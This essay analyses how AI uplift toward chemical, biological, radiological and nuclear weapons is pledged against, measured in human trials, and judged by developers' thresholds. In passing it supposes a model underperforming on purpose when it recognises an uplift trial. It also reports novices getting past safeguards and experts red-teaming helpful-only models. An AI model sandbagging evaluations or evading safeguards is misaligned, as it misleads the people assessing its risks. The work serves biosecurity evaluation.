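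The second half of the promise, about enabling misuse, has the opposite problem. Because the word "overall" doesn't apply to it, a signatory can't offset likely misuse against benefits. Read literally, it rules out any valuable tool that somebody is likely to misuse in a minor way. The signatories can't have meant that, since they believe the benefits of sharing scientific methods openly "strongly outweigh potential risks". They presumably meant serious misuse but didn't say so.

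Responsible Biodesign's rule on releasing software is more careful. Signatories start from openness and limit access to systems that present "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". On its own, "identified" would create a knowledge standard and reward a laboratory for not looking for risks. But signatories also promise to evaluate their software continuously and seek out all meaningful risks, and the suggested method is testing before release. A laboratory that skipped the tests would therefore break its promise even though it had identified no risks.

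Signatories are also supposed to judge a new tool "in the context of existing risks", which is very close to measuring uplift over a baseline.

The Asilomar Principles come closer still to a duty about uplift. Developers should recognise, before release, how a new capability may "lower practical barriers to weapons use or proliferation". A developer that in good faith failed to notice that its model lowered a barrier would still fall short if it could have noticed. The principles give no figure for how far a barrier must fall before it matters, and they omit chemical and radiological weapons. They describe what should happen next only in general terms. Developers should support stronger oversight as risks increase, and a company's legal, financial and institutional obligations should give overriding priority to preventing extinction.

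### Microsoft's rules for its models

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Despite the title, it is mainly a set of rules for how models behave. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a sort of constitution for the company's future models.

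Microsoft's draft rules for its AI models bar them from helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the draft includes "Absolute Constraints", which neither the businesses that deploy a model nor its users can override. For requests in general, the model is supposed to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, and how directly its answer could contribute, against the downside of refusing a legitimate request. Microsoft acknowledges that some authorised organisations, including ones doing dual-use research, may need capabilities that ordinary settings do not offer.

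Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft when it was published. It opened a six-week public consultation and planned to issue a revised version by the end of the year, for use in developing models from 2027. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the company asked readers where the language was "too loose to evaluate". Asking the same question might have improved the scientists' codes.

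Rules for models have an advantage over rules for people because outsiders can test compliance. They can send a model thousands of requests and count how often it refuses, but no one can test a chemist's sense of responsibility this way. The rules also apply to a model's answers regardless of what its makers knew or intended.

But if a model breaks the rule and helps somebody with a weapon, it isn't clear that any person has done wrong. Suppose our engineer worked at Microsoft and spent a year adding biology data to a model. The finished model would comply with the rule as long as it refused dangerous requests, even if she had greatly increased what a stranger could do after getting past the refusals. None of the reported constraints requires her to ask about the data or report her doubts. The first Asilomar principle has the same gap. It requires "AI systems" to reinforce the barriers against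 nuclear and biological weapons, but it doesn't name any person as responsible if they don't.

Elsewhere, Microsoft promises safety evaluations and reviews before and after it deploys a model. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a separate policy under which the company tracks whether models give significant uplift towards CBRN weapons. These are company commitments, so an engineer who wants to know her personal duties would have to look at the codes written for individuals.

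### Whether pledges change practice

A critic can reasonably doubt that a pledge will change anything if nobody loses a job, a grant or a membership for breaking it. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a short commentary on the protein designers' commitments, found them "relatively short on concrete actions". It also suggested that they might reassure the public and "forestall onerous regulations", which it seemed to regard as a benefit. If the critic is right, forestalling regulation would be a harm, because an empty promise would have delayed a law that might have worked.

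Pledges lead to more documents and meetings. OPCW (2016) reports that thirty scientists from 18 countries met in Kuala Lumpur and drafted a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics from the Hague Guidelines, within a year of the workshops that produced the guidelines. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of researchers who develop protein-modelling software, lists a roundtable in August 2024, a workshop in Copenhagen that November and a survey, all of which fed into a comment to the US government on AI models for chemistry and biology. A public event and another workshop followed in January 2025. The protein designers who signed the pledge had promised to review risks at regular meetings, and they seem to have at least partly complied. But the Institute for Protein Design held its summit before the pledge existed, so they might well have kept meeting without one.

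*Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) presents the January workshop's recommendations for better screening of DNA orders, assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools, and lasting forums for scientists and policy practitioners. The recommendations are addressed to funding bodies as well as scientists. Funders can withhold money, which is a stronger sanction than the disapproval of fellow signatories.

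DNA orders are the best place to look for changed conduct, because a purchase leaves a record. A laboratory that has designed a protein on a computer needs DNA to make it, and often buys that DNA from a specialist company. The company can screen the order by checking the sequence for hazards and confirming who the customer is. The protein designers regard this as a key checkpoint, since a designed protein can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Their third commitment is to buy only from providers that follow industry-standard screening practices.

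The industry began screening long before that promise. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from a consortium of engineering biologists, traces attention to screening back to 2006, when a journalist ordered a piece of a dangerous virus's DNA. In 2009 five major providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which developed a common screening protocol and had 23 members by 2022. A company must show that it can screen before it joins, but it does not have to show this again later.

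This history is evidence against the claim that voluntary rules never change anything, because competing companies accepted a cost and a common standard. It is weak evidence about the protein designers' pledge, which came fifteen years later. The consortium also tests whether companies can screen before admitting them, whereas protein designers join their pledge by signing it.

Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that executive orders from both President Biden and President Trump then made federal research funding conditional on buying from providers that screen. At least one provider, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, responded with a formal declaration. Its *Sequence screening* attests that the company complies with the rules for federally funded customers and promises to update the attestation if that changes. The company is vouching for itself, but it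 could presumably lose customers if the statement were false.

These conditions make the effect of the pledge hard to see. If an American signatory with a federal grant buys only screened DNA, she may be keeping her promise or protecting her grant. Researchers could learn more by studying laboratories without such grants and comparing signatories' purchases before and after March 2024 with those of similar scientists who didn't sign. No known study has made this comparison.

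The evidence is somewhat better for the fourth commitment, to help improve screening. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked on making screening hold up against advances in AI-assisted protein engineering, which is the kind of work the signatories promised. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz signed the commitments, and three of their co-authors appear on the accompanying list of supporters. But people who already care about screening are the most likely to sign a pledge about it, so their research may have led them to sign, rather than the pledge leading to the research.

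Some of those who value voluntary screening do not think it is enough. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* acknowledges that many of the largest and most responsible providers already screen and keep records voluntarily, but it calls for a legal requirement in the United States. This position makes sense because even if most of the industry follows a voluntary standard, a dangerous customer can still buy from a provider that doesn't.

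Pledges therefore seem able to change conduct, but the good evidence is for a specific, easily checked promise that came with a membership test and later with grant money. An auditor could check whether a laboratory buys screened DNA by looking at its invoices, but to check whether an engineer has refrained from work "likely to enable misuse", someone would first have to measure what her work enables people to do.

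## How uplift is measured in studies with people

To measure uplift, researchers give one group the model and a second group only the baseline, then set both groups the same task. They can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that resembles part of the work, or ask only for a plan. Several teams published such studies in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, novices with AI models did no better than novices with the internet, while in another they were more than three times as accurate as the baseline group.

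### Differences, ratios and odds

Let p₀ be the success rate of the baseline group and p₁ the success rate of the group with the model. Researchers compare the two rates in three common ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

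| Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | 6 |
| 40% | 41% | 1 point | 1.025 | 1.04 |

To know how much a model contributed, readers need the success rates both with and without it, because the ratio or the difference alone can mislead. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both a doubling, but if 1,000 people attempted the task, the first would add 10 successes and the second would add 400. A developer that reported only the ratio would hide this. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 41% both add 10 successes per 1,000 attempts, but the model accounts for half of all successes in the first case and one in 41 in the second. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many people will try, which experiments on volunteers cannot measure.

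The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio of success rates when success is rare, but further from 1 when success is common. The two are easy to confuse, and reading an odds ratio of 6 as "six times as likely to succeed" greatly overstates the effect if the success rate only doubled.

The word "uplift" covers all three measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term because the word does not specify a study's design, the quantity the study estimates, or the direction of the effect.

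### From recruitment to the decision rule

Researchers must first decide whose ability to measure. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 adults around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set both a minimum and a maximum level of training. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. The researchers reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on a model's advice, while people with more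 training might manage without it.

The second half of that reasoning is doubtful. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A study that admits only novices can't detect this kind of uplift.

Search engines now show AI-written answers without being asked, so researchers have to take steps to keep AI out of the internet-only group. Hong's team blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, and let the internet-only group read online forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional use of AI tools, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

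Researchers then assign participants to groups. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might pick the model, and the effect of their motivation would look like uplift. In Hong's trial, an independent statistician assigned people at random, using a public source of random numbers so that others could audit the draw. Gupta and colleagues call their design a randomised trial, but when explaining how they assigned participants, they describe only an attempt to balance the groups by experience with language models.

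Participants always know whether they have a model, so only the graders can be blind. Hong's team had two couriers mix the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. This works well for laboratory samples because a tube of cells looks the same whether or not a model helped the person who grew them. Blinding is harder with written work. Gupta's team removed accidental mentions of the model from participants' plans, but a model can also affect the writing style. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models wrote answers about 38 words longer on average, with more step-by-step lists. Graders might guess which plans had a model's help, or give a plan credit for looking thorough.

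Finally, the researchers should set a rule for interpreting the result before they see the data. Otherwise they can search through many outcomes for one that supports the conclusion they wanted. Most rules include a test of statistical significance, in which the researchers calculate the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they saw if the model made no difference. They usually call the result significant if that probability is below 5%. But a large gain can fail this test in a small study, and a trivial gain can pass it in a huge one, so a rule about *material* uplift also needs a minimum size for the gain.

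### The early trials

Gupta and colleagues list the earlier studies with human participants. The first two in the table below, by the think tank RAND and by OpenAI, were about biological threats. Debates over whether chatbots help usually start with these two studies.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning with the internet, or with the internet and a model | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
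| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | The internet, or the internet and GPT-4 | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Three groups, with versions of Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Work in a real laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people in each condition | Controlled trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4 |

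RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, so its result provides very little evidence about models released in 2026. It was not strong evidence of safety at the time either, because 15 teams are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The ratio of 2.53 warrants just as much caution, since one unusually able person in a group of eight can change the average substantially. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift found in Anthropic's trials nevertheless contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

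*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have samples that are too small, lack control conditions, and use frameworks too inconsistent for meaningful comparison. Descriptions of the studies also vary. Gupta and colleagues say in their text that OpenAI's study had no control group or random assignment, but their table lists it as a randomised trial.

### Plans for four kinds of weapon

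Gupta's team designed the Amazon and Nemesys study to do better on all three counts. They invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 took part. Each participant wrote a hypothetical plan for one kind of weapon, following a scenario the researchers supplied. The model was unreleased, and participants knew it only by a false name.

For each kind of weapon there were three groups of 35 to 49 people:

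- The *crossover* group spent six hours planning without the model. On a second day they had four hours to revise their plans with it.
- The *control-only* group planned without the model and did not return.
- The *treatment-only* group had the model from the start and did not return.

This let the researchers estimate two kinds of uplift. They estimated uplift in creating a plan by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. They estimated uplift in revising a plan by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

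At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. They rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and another expert stepped in when their scores were far apart. The researchers counted uplift as material if at least one measure improved in both comparisons. Each gain had to be significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of tests, and equal to at least 10% of the scale's range.

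| Domain | Material uplift | Share of assisted work rated expert-level or better | Plans rated likelier to succeed than past plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | On one of two measures |
| Biological | No | 19% | On neither |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | On both |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

In the chemical and radiological rows, experts gave the model's instruction top marks about equally often, but only the radiological plans passed the test for material uplift. Ratings of the instruction alone would not have shown this difference. A model can teach chemistry as well as someone with a doctorate and still add little if the internet group writes plans that are nearly as good.

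The last column is weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues compared the experts' average estimates that assisted plans would succeed with the share of known past plots that had reached the same stage. Few past radiological plots had reached the stage of use, so the threshold for that stage was 7%, compared with 55% for chemical weapons. The radiological plans averaged 23%, which was above their own threshold but would have been below the chemical one. This measure also has no control group, so a domain could pass the threshold even if the model hadn't helped.

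The comparison for revising plans also has a flaw, because nobody revised a plan without the model. The crossover group had four extra hours and a night to think, which may explain some of their improvement. The rule reduces this problem, since a gain in revising counts only if there is also a gain in creating. But the rule can also miss real help. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but this did not count as material because the two comparisons did not both pass. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. For radiological plans, the written results describe a significant technical gain in creating them but not the required gain in revising them.

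"No material uplift" in the other three domains means that the gains did not pass the rule. With fewer than 50 people in each group and a strict correction for multiple tests, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The radiological result is also uncertain, because nobody carried out the radiological plans and, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the experts were projecting whether plans would work. The researchers also told graders not to mark down short notes on steps that a participant could plainly have expanded with more time. This was fair to the participants but added more guesswork.

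Amazon then trained the model on adversarial examples aimed at the weak points the study had found, and updated its content filters. The paper reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested under the same framework. It gives no scores or participant numbers for the retest, so outsiders can't verify that result.

The paper also contains inconsistencies that matter to anyone who wants to reuse its thresholds. Material uplift is labeled "C0" in some places and "C4" in others. Reliability is "C6" in the list of definitions and "C3" in the results. A note under the main table attaches a 70% threshold to C3, but the text applies that threshold to a different criterion, whether the model gave practical instruction. A reader who relied on the note would conclude that no domain, not even the radiological one, had met the reliability criterion. The group sizes add up to 531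 instead of 527. The paper counts 67 experts in one place and 46 technical plus 32 operational experts in another, though those figures agree if the same 11 people graded both radiological and nuclear plans, as the text partly suggests. These problems don't overturn the main finding, but a company that used the criteria to decide on a release would need to settle what each one meant.

### Novices in real laboratories

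Someone with a good plan may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. In a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues explains that high scores on biology tests had left open whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with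 the safety classifiers switched off.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with models more than doubling it. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

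The model group did better on other outcomes. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. But attendance came after random assignment, so the people who stayed in each group may have differed in other ways. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

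Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few participants succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a result from the registered plan. Overall, the evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit, and it makes a very large one unlikely. It doesn't establish that there was no uplift, although the headline figures could be read that way.

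*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the other five. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without it. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three of those four and two of those three.

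If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The researchers call the study a pilot and say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

They also argue that studies of this kind should aim for a detailed description of how people use the model rather than for statistical power, because people differ too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. In their early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A developer could learn more about where novices fail from that observation than from a success rate. But a company can't learn from description alone whether a model makes success twice as likely, and it needs some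 basis for deciding whether to release the model.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Forty-seven had a technical background and usually did a single task, either with or without AI models. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions from task to task.

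Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of roughly 3.4. The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The effect is large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices also hadn't necessarily become experts, since some may have been passing on a model's answer without being able to tell whether it was right.

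Only one of the eight benchmarks showed no benefit, and on that one the internet group scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the key method, so participants had to interpret it instead of finding it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. Still, the result fits the idea that a model adds less when the baseline group already has the best source.

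### Why the results differ

The age of the models explains little of the gap between Hong's trial and Zhang's, because participants in both used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and, in some cases, Claude Opus 4. The biggest difference was the task, since Zhang's participants could submit a model's correct answer as their own, while Hong's had to carry out the advice by hand over several weeks.

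A long task also dilutes help with any one part of it. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%

If a model raised two of the steps to 80%, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.5⁵ × 0.8² = 2%. Olvera concludes that the overall odds will stay extremely low even if a model helps with some steps. But if the model raised every step to 80%, the chance would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Her conclusion therefore depends on models continuing to help with only some of the steps, an empirical assumption that may not hold for newer models.

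A study can show less if its task is too hard or too easy. When hardly anybody in either group succeeds, the model may have helped people a good deal without enabling them to finish, which is called a floor effect. Hong's team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far below all four numbers. The Los Alamos study had the opposite problem, because three of five people succeeded without ChatGPT. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, but this works only if a fair number of people with the model can complete it. They also suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would reduce the floor effect.

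Rare success also makes a study much more expensive. A standard approximation for the number of people each group needs is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate at the 5% significance level, a trial needs about 20 people in each group if the rate rises from 40% to 80%, about 350 if it rises from 6% to 12%, and about 2,300 if it rises from 1% to 2%. Hong's trial, the largest of its kind, had about 76 in each group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result, and that single tasks were more informative because their success rates were nearer 50%. However, a single task is a poorer guide to whether someone could do the whole job.

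The age of the models matters more when someone applies these results to a model released today. SecureBio and RAND analyzed what models told Hong's participants and found frequent errors. From this, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) infer in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier for novices. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. If bad advice was one of the barriers, a new trial would probably find more uplift. How much more is unknown, because novices would still have to carry out the advice, and no known trial has repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models.

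People's skill with the models also matters. On most of the tests for which Zhang's team had figures, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using models. In Hong's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Using the models more did not help, at least in cell culture, so the missing skill may have been knowing what to ask and when to doubt the answer. The effect of motivation is also unknown. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* defines harmful uplift as the advantage a "determined user" gains, but Hong's participants were paid volunteers who were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined person would get more out of a model but also more out of the internet, so greater motivation could widen or narrow the gap between the two groups.

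The studies also differed in their safeguards. Hong's trial ran with the classifiers off, so it measured what the models could do without them. In Zhang's study the safeguards were on, and the abstract states that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting past them. The main text states only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, and some of these participants may have met refusals but not thought them worth writing down. Either way, the safeguards did not stop novices with models from doing much better than those without.

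A model may also underperform if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's uplift results. Researchers who suspected this could look for signs of it in the transcripts, but recruiting more people would not fix it.

Some of these factors can change after a model's release. Uplift can rise without any change to the model if novices learn to ask better questions, or if somebody builds a tool that asks the questions for them. A figure that was accurate when the developer ran its trial before launch would then be too low.

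## How developers and outside bodies decide that a model gives uplift

A trial with people takes months to plan and run, and companies release models faster than that, so developers often have to judge uplift without measuring it. Anthropic's (2026) online summaries of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, list three new models for September 2026 and a fourth, Claude Haiku 5.5, for October. The company ran only automated chemical and biological tests on Haiku because it did not consider Haiku a frontier model.

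Developers usually start with proxy tests, which need no human user. The model answers questions or carries out a task on a computer, and a person or another model marks the result. In expert red-teaming, specialists then spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. The developer compares these results, along with those of any uplift study it has, with a capability threshold it wrote in advance. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't show that it doesn't, the developer applies stronger safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for a release.

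There is no formula for inferring what a novice could do from a test score, so a finding of uplift depends heavily on how the company interprets the evidence.

### Proxy tests

One of the best-known proxy tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Virologists with internet access who answered questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Anthropic used the test in June 2026 when it judged whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached its CB-1 threshold. Newer models have probably passed o3's score, but for tests for that threshold, Anthropic's October summaries only compare Claude models with each other and give no figures.

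The format of a test strongly affects scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. With five statements, a random guess is right one time in 32, compared with one in five on an ordinary multiple-choice question. OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio to test ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the human average on that set as 40%. That is nearly twice the virologists' average on the published test, and the format may explain much of the gap. The people tested may also have differed, since OpenAI doesn't describe them. A claim that a model "beats experts" means little without knowing the test's format and who the experts were.

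A high score shows that a model can answer well-posed questions. A novice has to notice that an experiment has failed, describe the failure accurately, recognise the right answer and then do the work by hand. In the Boston laboratory trial, novices gained at most a modest benefit from models that did well on tests like these. The score also doesn't measure what a novice could do without the model, because a good textbook might contain the same answer.

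Proxy tests are better at ruling uplift out than at establishing it. If a model can't answer questions that any weapons project would raise, even when skilled testers prompt it, it probably can't help much with such a project. But capable models no longer get low scores. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored above the human average on OpenAI's virology set, so developers could no longer use that set to rule out uplift from a new model.

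A low score can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or more time might bring out more ability. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed. It stopped running long chains of searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It did worse than o3 on two of the tests, so someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that it was the weaker system.

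Web browsing can instead inflate a model's score, because a model that finds the answer key online scores well without solving anything. OpenAI calls this contamination and tries to remove its effect. After a more thorough clean-up, o3 scored lower on one laboratory test than OpenAI had first published. Removing contamination makes sense for measuring reasoning, but retrieval can also matter for uplift. A model adds nothing by finding a page that a novice would have found in a minute, but it may add a lot if the search would have taken the novice a month.

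### What experts add

Unlike a fixed set of questions, experts can follow up on an answer, ask for the next step and notice a plausible mistake. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a "helpful-only" version, one trained not to refuse requests. The experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It did about as well as a specialist on knowledge questions but less well when it had to act through other software.

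The experts also expected the system to give the most help to graduate students and to researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced people would still need practical skills and judgement, and the system gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. However, OpenAI's threshold was about novices, so the experts' strongest finding was about people the threshold did not cover.

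Experts' estimates of uplift are also only opinions. Specialists and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices in the Boston trial would finish the tasks, with or without a model. An expert can tell that an answer is correct but may find it hard to imagine not understanding it.

Two other groups examined the same system. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security company, found no significant uplift in designing new threats beyond what existing resources offer. SecureBio's eight testers found the agent roughly level with o3 on tasks that did not benefit much from finding and combining sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten very hard questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which tends to favor any model compared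 with it.

### Where companies draw the line

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a web page about the company's policy, defines CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the 2026 wording of CB-2. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for misuse of this kind. Companies can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

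| Threshold | What a model must do to reach it | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to get and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Known chemical and biological |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a weapon | New chemical and biological |
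| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Chemical and biological |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | Chemical and biological |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Give people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | All four |
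| EU Code of Practice | No fixed level; companies set their own for risks such as much lower barriers to entry | All four |

The definitions all depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and none gives a number. The Amazon study's rule for material uplift was much more exact and required a gain of at least a tenth of the scale in two separate comparisons. A company using such a rule would need a trial for every important release. The looser wording lets it decide on the evidence it has, but two honest people could disagree about whether that evidence shows that the model meets the definition.

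OpenAI measures uplift against a 2021 baseline, which predates rivals' chatbots, so the measured uplift doesn't shrink as those chatbots improve.

The EU's code requires signatories to assess their most capable models for a few risks, including CBRN weapons. It also covers accidents, which the companies' misuse thresholds leave out. But each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk, so two signatories could reach different decisions about equally capable models and both comply.

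A company can also reword its threshold. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of its policy, a model reaches CB-2 only if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to change which models are covered. A model that saves a competent team a year of work but can't replace the team's best scientist could meet the old threshold but would not meet the new one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, despite the help it could give well-resourced groups. That judgement fits the new definition much better than the old one.

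### ChatGPT agent: acting without proof

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated its capability in biology and chemistry as High. OpenAI's threshold for High was that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this.

The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier model OpenAI tested but below the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%). On questions about knowledge that people usually pick up only by doing the work, every model beat the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (63%), but none reached the experts' consensus score (80%). On the virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors.

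OpenAI gave a different reason for its decision. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was a little better. Enough small improvements can take a model past the threshold, so a company that waits for a large jump between one model and the next might never see one.

A simple calculation shows why a company should act before it has proof. Let *p* be the probability that the model really has the dangerous ability, *L* the expected harm from releasing such a model without safeguards, *e* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost, including the legitimate research they would block. The safeguards are worth having if:

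p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

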